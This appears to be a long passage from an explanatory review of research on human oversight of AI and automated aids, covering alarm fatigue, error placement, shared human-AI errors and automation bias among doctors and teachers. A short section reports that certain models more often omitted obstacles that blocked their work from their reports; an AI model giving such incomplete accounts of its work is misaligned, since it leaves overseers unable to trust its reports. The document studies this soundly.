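Laboratory results show that people can come to ignore alarms, but not that they always do. The participants who ignored nearly all alarms in the chemical-plant experiments had no way to check them. Students in the gauge experiment could check the alarms, and false ones mostly made the students slower.

Air traffic controllers can also check alerts, because they see the aircraft on their own screens. Wickens and others (2009) examined records of real alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft. Nearly half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded.

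These controllers seem to have left alerts unanswered because they could tell which ones didn't matter. This is reassuring about skilled people who follow a situation continuously, but it may not apply to someone who looks at a case only when an alarm sounds, or who needs several minutes to check each one.

In medicine, the usual term is alert fatigue. When software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations and other problems produces too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, doctors may dismiss them whether or not they matter. Researchers often treat the override rate, the share of alerts that doctors dismiss, as a sign of alert fatigue.

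A high override rate isn't good evidence of fatigue, because dismissing an irrelevant alert is the right thing to do. In the example with a base rate of 1%, an overseer with perfect judgement would dismiss 85% of the alarms. To detect fatigue, researchers need to know how many of the dismissed alerts were correct.

Systematic reviews of alerts for doctors rarely report whether overriding the alerts was appropriate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 such reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray, Wilson and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether these common measures capture fatigue.

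Ray and colleagues describe a study in which doctors' override rates varied widely by type of alert. Warnings about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, but not the highest override rate. Doctors may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, perhaps because the warnings were badly designed. If they had simply grown tired of alerts, they would probably have overridden all types at similar rates. A hospital that reduced the number of warnings might therefore remove useful ones without solving the problem.

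Researchers have proposed measuring alert fatigue as a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes, but nobody has yet validated this measure. The medical evidence shows that doctors override many alerts, but it doesn't establish how often false alarms cause them to ignore true ones.

### AI reviewers and agents

An AI reviewer that flags likely mistakes in someone else's work is a kind of alarm, so the share of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate of mistakes. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it reviews an assistant that is wrong 30% of the time, 89% of its flags are correct. If a better assistant that is wrong 1% of the time replaces the first, only 15% of the flags are correct, although the reviewer hasn't changed.

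Improving the assistant can therefore make its reviewer seem worse. People may start dismissing its flags just when errors are rare and people are less likely to spot them unaided. A team that switches to a better assistant should expect this and judge the reviewer by how many errors it finds per hour of checking, not by the share of its flags that are correct.

Permission requests from coding agents also resemble an alarm that is nearly always false, so the cry-wolf effect may be one reason most testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command.

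An assistant also commits the equivalent of a miss when it doesn't report a problem it encountered. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

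*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can therefore score about the same overall while making more of a kind of error that users find especially hard to notice.

Suppose an agent meets an obstacle in 5% of its tasks and fails to mention it in a fifth of those cases. About one in every 100 reports that mention no obstacle is then misleading. If the agent omits obstacles twice as often, about two in every 100 are misleading, and a user who relies on those reports might not find out about either.

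In the gauge experiment, students learned after every trial whether they had responded correctly, and those with the miss-prone aid went along with only 5% of its misses. Someone who delegates a long task to an agent may get no such feedback, and misses can make people rely less on an aid's silence only if they find out about them. So it seems likely that an agent's omissions will mostly lead to over-reliance, while a reviewer's false flags, which are easier to notice, will mostly lead to under-reliance. Neither the alarm experiments nor OpenAI's tests show this directly, and OpenAI tested only the models' reports, not how users responded to them.

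### Errors that favour one answer

Some aids choose among several answers and give one of them too often. A common cause is class imbalance, in which one outcome is over- or under-represented in a model's training data. Von Felten and colleagues studied its effect on 46 adults in the UK, who diagnosed fictional patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of the three diseases and another mostly on dengue cases. Participants saw 60 patients with each model and gave their own answer before seeing its advice.

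The researchers selected the patients so that each model's advice was right exactly half the time. Participants nevertheless treated the two models very differently.

| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (switching to right advice) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Relative self-reliance (resisting wrong advice) | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Participants who used the dengue-heavy model were better at resisting wrong advice but rejected far more of the right advice. The researchers suggest that people noticed the model's bias and stopped relying on it. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, if a prediction of dengue is treated as the alarm.

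The experiment also tested base-rate neglect. Participants had read that colds were the most common of the three diseases and that dengue was very rare in Europe. Before seeing any advice, they chose dengue less often than colds, so they had not ignored the base rates completely. But they chose influenza about as often as colds.

After participants saw advice, their odds of choosing dengue over a cold fell by about a fifth with the balanced model and rose by more than half with the dengue-heavy one. As the trials went on, participants using the dengue-heavy model also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw its advice, while those using the balanced model became less likely to. Participants could thus pick up a model's bias while rejecting most of its correct advice. The researchers conclude that the model's bias and people's neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

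The results for reliance are harder to interpret because the patients didn't match the base rates that participants had read about. Many patients in the dengue-heavy model's set really had dengue. A participant who believed the description of dengue as very rare would have rejected correct dengue advice, and that would have counted as under-reliance. Among ordinary patients in Europe, a person who ignored the same model's dengue diagnoses would usually be right, because nearly all of them would be false alarms.

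## Does it matter which items the assistant gets wrong, and when?

Two assistants that are each wrong on 10% of items can be very different to oversee. One might fail on sums that anyone could check in their head, and the other on questions that only a specialist could answer. These assistants differ in error placement, meaning which items they get wrong. Error placement affects how much people trust an assistant and how many of its errors they catch. These two effects often conflict, because the errors that people spot most easily also tend to reduce their trust the most.

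### Easy errors and trust

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested the idea that people lose trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy. In one experiment, participants looked for targets using an automated aid that missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. Those whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

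It makes sense to doubt a human colleague who fails an easy task, since someone who can't add probably can't do algebra either. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that people apply the same reasoning to AI, and call this human projection. Under human projection, people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, so they treat a failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability and a success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability.

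One study used 414 maths problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, solved 82% of them and the average person 67%. The model's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem, yet the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of 222 others who predicted a person's results. When participants learned that the AI had failed on a problem, they lowered their expectations of it more if the problem was easy.

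Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. Every answer was useless, but some were further off than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimate of the chatbot's performance 80% more than the other parents did. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39% of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or about 6 people and 15, so the evidence on actual use is weak. The chatbot was highly accurate, so the stranger mistakes led some parents to pass up a good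 tool.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, varied which items were labelled wrongly while holding accuracy constant. Participants read 30 sentences, each labelled as describing a jacket or a laptop, and marked each label right or wrong. In three versions of the task, 8 of the 30 labels were wrong, so accuracy was always 73%. The errors were on easy sentences (such as one that mentioned pockets and a hood), on difficult ones, or on ones so vague that people in an earlier test had done no better than chance. Afterwards, participants estimated on average that 66% of the labels had been right when the errors were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones and 78% when they were on the vague ones.

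People may judge a system more harshly for easy errors than for hard ones, but these figures could also have another explanation. Participants had accepted 64%, 79% and 86% of the labels in the three versions, so their estimates may reflect how many errors they noticed. They also didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels, so the result isn't specific to AI.

The experiment with the diagram-drawing tool, by contrast, found no clear difference between errors on simple diagrams and errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more, but average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a true gap of about 3 cents, which is roughly how much two additional errors lowered bids. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect, but a modest one remains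 possible.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict, including what the researchers measured. In a questionnaire, participants who had seen easy errors became less positive about how much AI helps them, even though they bid about the same. People's beliefs may therefore change without affecting what they will pay. But this can't be the whole explanation, because easy errors changed people's behavior in the target-detection experiments and their choices in the parenting experiment.

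The visibility of an error probably matters more than the difficulty of the item. In the labelling task, easy errors were more noticeable than hard ones, but in the diagram experiment every failure was obvious to everyone. Participants in the diagram experiment also saw ten results, whereas those in the maths experiment updated their expectations after a single result, when the difficulty of the problem was one of the few clues they had.

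The pattern of errors was also easy to see, since the tool failed on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with weaknesses that humans don't have, as long as they can see what it can and can't do. People readily rely on calculators, which can multiply huge numbers but can't read a sentence. In an exploratory analysis, errors on simple diagrams did reduce bids among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI, but only when they had seen five errors. Errors on easy items therefore seem most likely to harm trust when people know little else about the system.

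### Early, recent and clustered errors

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had participants drive a simulated farm vehicle with a collision-warning system that made errors throughout the session, only in the first half, or only in the second half. The more recent the errors were, the less participants trusted the system and the less reliable they judged it to be. An aid that makes its errors early can therefore leave a better impression than one that makes the same number late.

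Other studies have found that people react more strongly to early errors, according to *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024). The two findings may be compatible. Participants in the vehicle simulation couldn't remove the warning system, so one that failed early had time to improve before they rated it. Outside the laboratory, someone disappointed by an assistant on the first day may stop using it and never see it improve.

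*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which teams of experienced players had AI teammates that could answer some questions on their own. A team could mute an AI teammate for the rest of the game, and the researchers calculated when each muting would have earned the most points. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. When they muted too early, they did so by almost ten questions on average in a 20-question game. Gor and colleagues suggest that early drops in accuracy led teams to give up on an AI prematurely. This standard for timing is strict, because finding the best moment required knowing how the AI would do on later questions. Eight of the nine teams still gained points by muting.

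An aid's failures also tend to change people's trust and checking more than its correct recommendations do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this in participants who supervised a simulated system with help from an aid that diagnosed faults.

Few studies seem to compare clustered and scattered errors directly. Sanchez describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a process with an automatic pump. Their trust fell when the pump failed and recovered promptly once it worked again. But during a long run of failures, trust began to rise while the pump was still failing, probably because people had become used to the failures. If this is typical, ten failures in a row would damage trust less than ten separate ones.

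Clusters might also make errors easier to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people were briefly alert after a visible failure, so an overseer who has just found one error may also find others near it. If nobody notices the first error in a cluster, though, nothing alerts them to the rest.

### Does distrust spread from one task to another?

A general-purpose assistant may draft letters well but handle figures badly. Ideally, people would judge it separately on each task. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment with 611 people to test whether people do this.

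Participants played farmers who predicted how much water two fictional crops would need, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. One crop was fairly easy to predict because the researchers told them which factor mattered most and which to ignore. For the other, they had to work out the rule themselves. They saw 20 example predictions by an AI system for each crop and made ten practice predictions with feedback. They then made ten predictions for money, choosing each time whether to use their own prediction or delegate to the AI.

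For some participants, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, it did so for only one crop and made large errors on the other. The experiment had two settings, one where the crops' needs varied unpredictably by a small amount every time and one where they varied rarely but by a lot. The table shows how often people delegated a crop for which the AI made the best possible predictions.

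| Crop and setting | AI also good on the other crop | AI poor on the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small frequent variation | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop, large rare variation | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small frequent variation | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, large rare variation | 71% | 82% |

People also distrusted the AI more on the easy crop when it was bad at the hard one. They delegated the easy crop 11 percentage points less, even though the AI's predictions for it had not changed. On the hard crop, one difference could be due to chance and the other went in the opposite direction.

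It can be reasonable to let an assistant's failure on one task count against it on another, if the tasks are similar and there is little direct evidence about the second. But participants here had seen 30 of the AI's predictions for each crop. In the setting with large rare variation, they judged its advantage on the easy crop about equally well whether or not it failed on the hard one, yet they delegated less when it failed.

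The rise from 71% to 82% surprised the researchers. These participants rated the AI as less trustworthy overall but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop. Perhaps people see an AI as a specialist when it is bad at what they can do and good at what they can't. Only one of the four comparisons showed such a rise, so the result needs replication.

The spread of distrust also did less harm than a general reluctance to delegate. Even when the AI was as good as possible on both crops, participants made about half of the easy predictions themselves. In the setting with small, frequent variation, their own predictions were off by 7.8 units on average and the AI's by 2.5.

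The two crops were very similar, which may have encouraged people to lump them together. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues (2024) in which people used an AI's performance in maths to judge its performance in physics, but not in literature. People who come to distrust an assistant's spreadsheets may therefore also distrust its accounts, but not its translations.

Erlei and colleagues also compared errors of different sizes. Two faulty AIs had the same average error, but one was moderately wrong every time and the other was badly wrong half the time. On the easy crop, there was moderate evidence that people punished the steady errors more than the large ones. The large errors weren't rare, so this doesn't show how people would respond to a severe error once in a thousand uses.

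### Hard errors get past more people

Catching errors matters as well as trust, since an assistant that people distrust may do little harm if they catch its mistakes. Participants in every version of the labelling task saw the same 30 sentences, so their acceptance rates can be compared when all ten labels in a group were right and when eight of the ten were wrong.

| Sentences | Labels accepted when all ten were right | Labels accepted when eight were wrong |
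|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99–100% | 21% |
| Difficult | 90–91% | 58% |
| Impossible | 78–80% | 67% |

Assuming people accepted the two remaining right labels at their usual rate, they accepted about 1% of wrong labels on easy sentences, 50% on difficult ones and 64% on impossible ones. Of eight errors, they would have caught nearly all on easy sentences, four on difficult ones and three on impossible ones. On the impossible sentences they rejected about 36% of wrong labels but also about 21% of right ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Some said they accepted the label whenever they were in doubt.

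People therefore accepted almost no errors from the version they thought least accurate and the most from the version they thought most accurate. A company that chose between three such systems by asking its users would probably pick the one whose errors they were worst at catching. It could avoid this by checking a sample of accepted output against known correct answers.

### The ceiling set by shared errors

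An overseer can catch an assistant's error only if they know better than the assistant on that item. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and a person working alone would be wrong on 200 even when taking full care. The number of the assistant's errors that the person can catch depends on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

| How the errors overlap | Assistant wrong, person right | Both wrong | Most items the two could get right together |
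|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| By chance (independent) | 80 | 20 | 980 |
| As much as possible | 0 | 100 | 900 |

If a person answers 80% of items correctly on their own, and their errors are independent of the assistant's, they know enough to catch up to 80 of its 100 errors. If the assistant's errors all fall on items the person also gets wrong, the person can catch none of them, even though the assistant's error rate and the person's skill are unchanged.

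Overseers can't raise this ceiling by paying more attention. An overseer who works carefully through an item they don't understand will reach a wrong answer of their own, and if it matches the assistant's, checking makes them more confident in the error. Warnings to be vigilant, smaller workloads and rest breaks can bring an overseer closer to 80 catches in the independent case, but they would achieve nothing in the last row. If the errors are independent, an overseer who catches 60 of the 100 has caught three-quarters of what they could, and no overseer could meet a manager's demand for 90.

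The example assumes that the 200 errors come from gaps in knowledge, but some of a person's errors are slips. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, separated the two by showing people the same display twice and asking them to find a letter T among Ls. People might well find the T the second time if they had missed it through a slip, but they would miss it again if the error was what the researchers call deterministic. Nearly all misses were slips when the letters were clear, but there was a mixture when the letters were hard to see. Highlighting the position of every letter then reduced misses, mainly the deterministic ones, although people took longer.

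Changing how people check can therefore raise the ceiling where extra effort can't. An overseer might look something up, run a calculation or ask a colleague with different expertise. They may also recognise a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one. Aarons could not have recited the trial testimony from memory, but he could have searched the transcript for the witnesses' names. In the quiz tournament, teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor their AI teammates had it at first, sometimes by using part of what an AI had suggested.

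Real errors seem to overlap more than chance would predict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions from nine sources to a small AI model, GPT-5-mini, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested skills including factual knowledge, reading long texts and spotting deception. After the researchers excluded one source that was too easy for the AI, the model was right on 68.9% of questions and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions.

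People were right on less than a third of the AI's errors, or 8.9% of all questions. If the errors had been independent, people would have been right on about half of them, or 15.5% of all questions. The figure is lower partly because some sources had questions that were hard for both people and the AI. Assuming independence only within each source gives about 12%, which is still more than 8.9%. Always choosing correctly between the person and the AI would have raised accuracy only from 68.9% to about 78%. The best real method, which chose based on how confident each was, reached 69.3%.

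Human and AI errors also overlapped in the quiz tournament, although its writers designed the questions to suit the different strengths of people and AI. Teams were right at first on 42.8% of the questions they answered with their AI teammates. On questions that both AIs got wrong, the teams were right only about 16% of the time. These figures come from online workers answering general questions and from quiz players. Doctors or engineers checking work in their own field might share fewer errors with an AI.

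### Can people learn where an assistant fails?

An overseer who knows where errors tend to fall can concentrate on those items, as with the invoices from the supplier with messy paperwork. If 1,000 items contain 100 errors, and 80 of those are in a recognisable group of 200 items, checking that group covers all 80, whereas checking 200 items would cover only about 20 errors if they were scattered at random.

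In *Beyond Accuracy*, a paper on the mental models people form of AI systems, Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue that how well a person and an AI do together depends not only on the AI's accuracy but also on whether the person knows its error boundary, the line between the cases it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. This boundary should be easiest to learn when a person can state it in a few words and the system rarely departs from it. It is useful to know that an assistant misreads handwriting, but it would be much less useful to know that it fails on a third of long documents if nothing distinguishes that third from the rest.

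Dreyfuss and Raux tested learning with a boundary that was about as simple as possible. Participants assigned maths problems to either a human or an AI, and a colour marked each problem as one of two types. Humans were right on 78% of the type that people found easy and 23% of the hard type, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. With an equal mix of the two types, this policy would have got 72% of the problems right, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything.

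After 60 decisions with feedback, participants chose a policy for a final set of problems. Among those who had worked with an AI made to resemble a person, for example by having a name and typing out its answers, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave every problem to the AI. Among those who had worked with the same AI presented as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the difference fits the idea of projection. Someone who thinks of ability as a single scale, as we tend to with people, will conclude that an AI that beats humans on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones.

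Even in the better group, more than a quarter of people chose wrongly, although they faced only two types of problem, with clear labels and immediate feedback. A modern assistant does thousands of kinds of task without labels, and its abilities are uneven, which researchers call a jagged frontier. An early and much-repeated example was that ChatGPT could pass a business-school exam but miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Developers have since fixed many such failures, but the unevenness remains. In *TASTE*, for example, frontier models performed near chance at choosing between research proposals. Each new version can also change which tasks the assistant gets wrong, so users have to learn them again.

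An assistant's stated confidence does not always show which of its answers are doubtful. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and on questions about deception its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the quiz tournament, when teams revised an answer based on the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time.

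Experience helped the quiz teams more. At first they knew their AI teammates only by nicknames, but they later tended to pick the ones that performed better. When two AIs gave conflicting answers and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later. They were also up to 30% more likely to mute an AI on topics where AIs did badly, such as music. However, these were keen experts who soon learned whether each answer had been right, and many people who oversee AI at work get no such feedback.

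### Advice on the items where the AI is least sure

Many plans for human oversight send people the items on which an AI is least confident. Xu and colleagues tested this on 122 such questions. The AI was right on 37.7% of them and unaided people on 28.4%. People in another condition saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and were right on 38.3%.

Most of that gain came from questions the AI answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. So the advice gave people right answers they lacked but did little to help them catch the AI's errors. People working with the AI were about as accurate as the AI alone.

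Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the figures alone aren't enough to show it. Over-reliance would be expected to lower people's accuracy where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy didn't fall. People rarely got these questions right to begin with, so they had few right answers to lose and little knowledge to help them correct the AI. But the researchers also found that people gave too much weight to the AI's first suggestion and too little to the second, even when the second was right. On tedious questions, some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. Shared errors and over-reliance probably both played a part.

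### When two AI systems agree

In the quiz tournament, each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs and then chose a final answer. The teams used this advice well overall. They gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a right suggestion 3.9% of the time. But these rates differed greatly depending on where the AIs made errors.

When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time. When a team was wrong and one AI had made the same mistake, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this failure to confirmation bias. It may also have been reasonable, because the team and one AI outnumbered the AI that was right. In either case, an error that the assistant shares with the overseer both escapes notice and looks like independent support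 for the overseer's wrong answer.

Agreement between two AIs is stronger evidence that an answer is right when their errors are more independent. Suppose each is right on 60 of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 36 questions and both are wrong on 16. If they give the same wrong answer on a quarter of those 16, they agree on 40 questions and are right on 36 of them, so an answer they agree on is 90% likely to be right. If the second AI is a copy of the first, they agree on all 100 questions, and their shared answer is only 60% likely to be right.

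An overseer who sees two matching answers can't tell which of these situations applies. Many products use the same few underlying models, and even the 16 AIs in the tournament drew on a handful of them. A company that adds a second AI to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects, and its staff may become more willing to accept errors both systems make.

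## What happens when professionals are given wrong AI advice in their own work?

In experiments with simulated cases, wrong AI advice has made doctors, nurses and teachers much less accurate, even though they are accountable for the results and know their own work better than online workers know the answers to general questions. In a trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, patients did at least as well with AI as without it. These findings are compatible, because the trial measures results across all cases, not only those where the AI is wrong.

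### Two experiments from 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Radiologists gave the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but between 20% and 46% of the time, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

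The researchers had made up the suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the study therefore measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they use a real product. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists less vigilant, as happened before the first failures in the experiments on automated aids. The radiologists never read mammograms without a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of their mistakes they would have made without one.

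Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased models used irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

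Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Among clinicians who also saw images showing what the model had based its prediction on, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain the losses, because the clinicians did better without advice.

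### Experiments since 2025

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested whether doctors trained in AI would resist its mistakes. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

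Physicians with unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received flawed advice in three of their six cases. If both groups did equally well on the cases with sound advice, the second group was right on only about 62% of the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't prevent the harm.

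In another experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient from 1 to 10. The researchers scored participants on how much more worried they were about patients who were heading for an emergency than about the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A drop of 100% means that participants were equally worried about both groups, and a larger drop means they were more worried about the patients who were not heading for an emergency.

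The AI did badly on cases that participants found easy without it, so they knew enough to catch these errors, unlike the overseers whose errors overlap with the assistant's. But the percentages come from the AI's best and worst predictions, so they don't describe its typical effect. They are also weak evidence about experienced nurses, because licensed nurses made up less than 3% of the sample. Ohio State University, where the researchers work, describes the students as mostly undergraduates with varying clinical training.

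A study published in July 2026 tested readers of screening mammograms with errors made by a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers first worked without AI, then with it six weeks later. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, missing 14 cancers and raising false alarms on 14 healthy women.

The typical reader found 71% of the 14 missed cancers (about ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases slightly less thoroughly with the AI, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the extra misses. Readers may have looked at the right places and dismissed what they saw, as some participants in the life-support experiment apparently did.

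More surprisingly, readers correctly cleared more of the healthy women the AI had wrongly flagged when they used the AI than when they worked alone. The typical reader cleared 21% of these women alone and 39% with the AI. If readers had followed the AI, they would have cleared fewer. The AI gave each suspicious area a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. On one healthy woman's mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so when the AI had marked three areas with scores of 35, 35 and 10.

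Readers therefore seem to have become less ready to call women back for more tests (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms), whether the AI had missed a cancer or raised a false alarm. This shift would explain both results better than deference to the AI alone, although deference may have contributed to the missed cancers.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

Professionals might accept the same mistakes from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, graded 5 out of 10, and could change the grade. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the right grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers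 and 2 for others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the right one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Grade of 5 was | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the grade was too harsh. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

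The label's effect is small compared with the errors that teachers made under either label. Whichever label they saw, they ended up further from the right grade when the suggested 5 was too lenient. But the suggestion may not have caused all of this error, since a teacher might feel that a student who tried deserves more than 2 out of 10. The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it provides good evidence about the label but not about how much harm a wrong suggestion does.

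In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness in an AI as competence. The teachers' ratings give only limited support for this. They rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. They also gave these ratings only after choosing a grade.

Professionals may keep trusting an AI even when evidence contradicts it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted patients into two groups, although a treatment worked equally well for both. Physicians trusted the AI's classifications and did not use the available information to override them. In the second experiment the treatment had no effect on anyone, and the physicians did not notice. People can also fail to learn from outcomes without AI, so this alone does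 not show that the AI caused the failure.

Doctors may also sense that something is wrong with an AI's advice without being able to correct it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed patients from real hospital records, then saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better, and sometimes worse. They tended to rate these answers as neutral or poor, so they had not accepted them uncritically. An unchanged diagnosis means the doctor gained nothing from the model's help, but it isn't evidence of harm.

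The next table lists the main experiments. Their figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different tasks and measured different kinds of success.

| Study | Participants | Share of items with wrong advice | Source of errors | Unaided | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 (30%), after 10 right ones | Seeded | Not measured | 80–82% correct | 20–46% correct |
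| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | 3 of 6 (50%) | Seeded, through a biased model | 73.0% correct | 75.9% (standard model) | 61.7% correct |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 (50%) | Seeded | Not measured | 90.5% correct | About 62% (estimate) |
| AI Frontiers | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | No count given | Apparently natural | Baseline for comparison | 53–67% better | 96–120% worse |
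| AuntMinnie | 10 mammogram readers | 28 of 60 (47%) | Natural | Found 71% of cancers the AI missed | Not given | Found 39% of the same cancers |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | 1 of 1 (100%) | Seeded | Not measured | Not tested | 1.4–1.9 points from the right grade |

Even when a study uses mistakes the AI actually made, they may not appear as often as they would in practice. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a 2021 trial with 22 physicians, the AI's own list of ten possible diagnoses lacked the right one in 8 of 16 cases. Researchers need plenty of errors to study how people respond to them, so the average accuracy in such a study is a poor guide to accuracy at work.

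### Does expertise protect?

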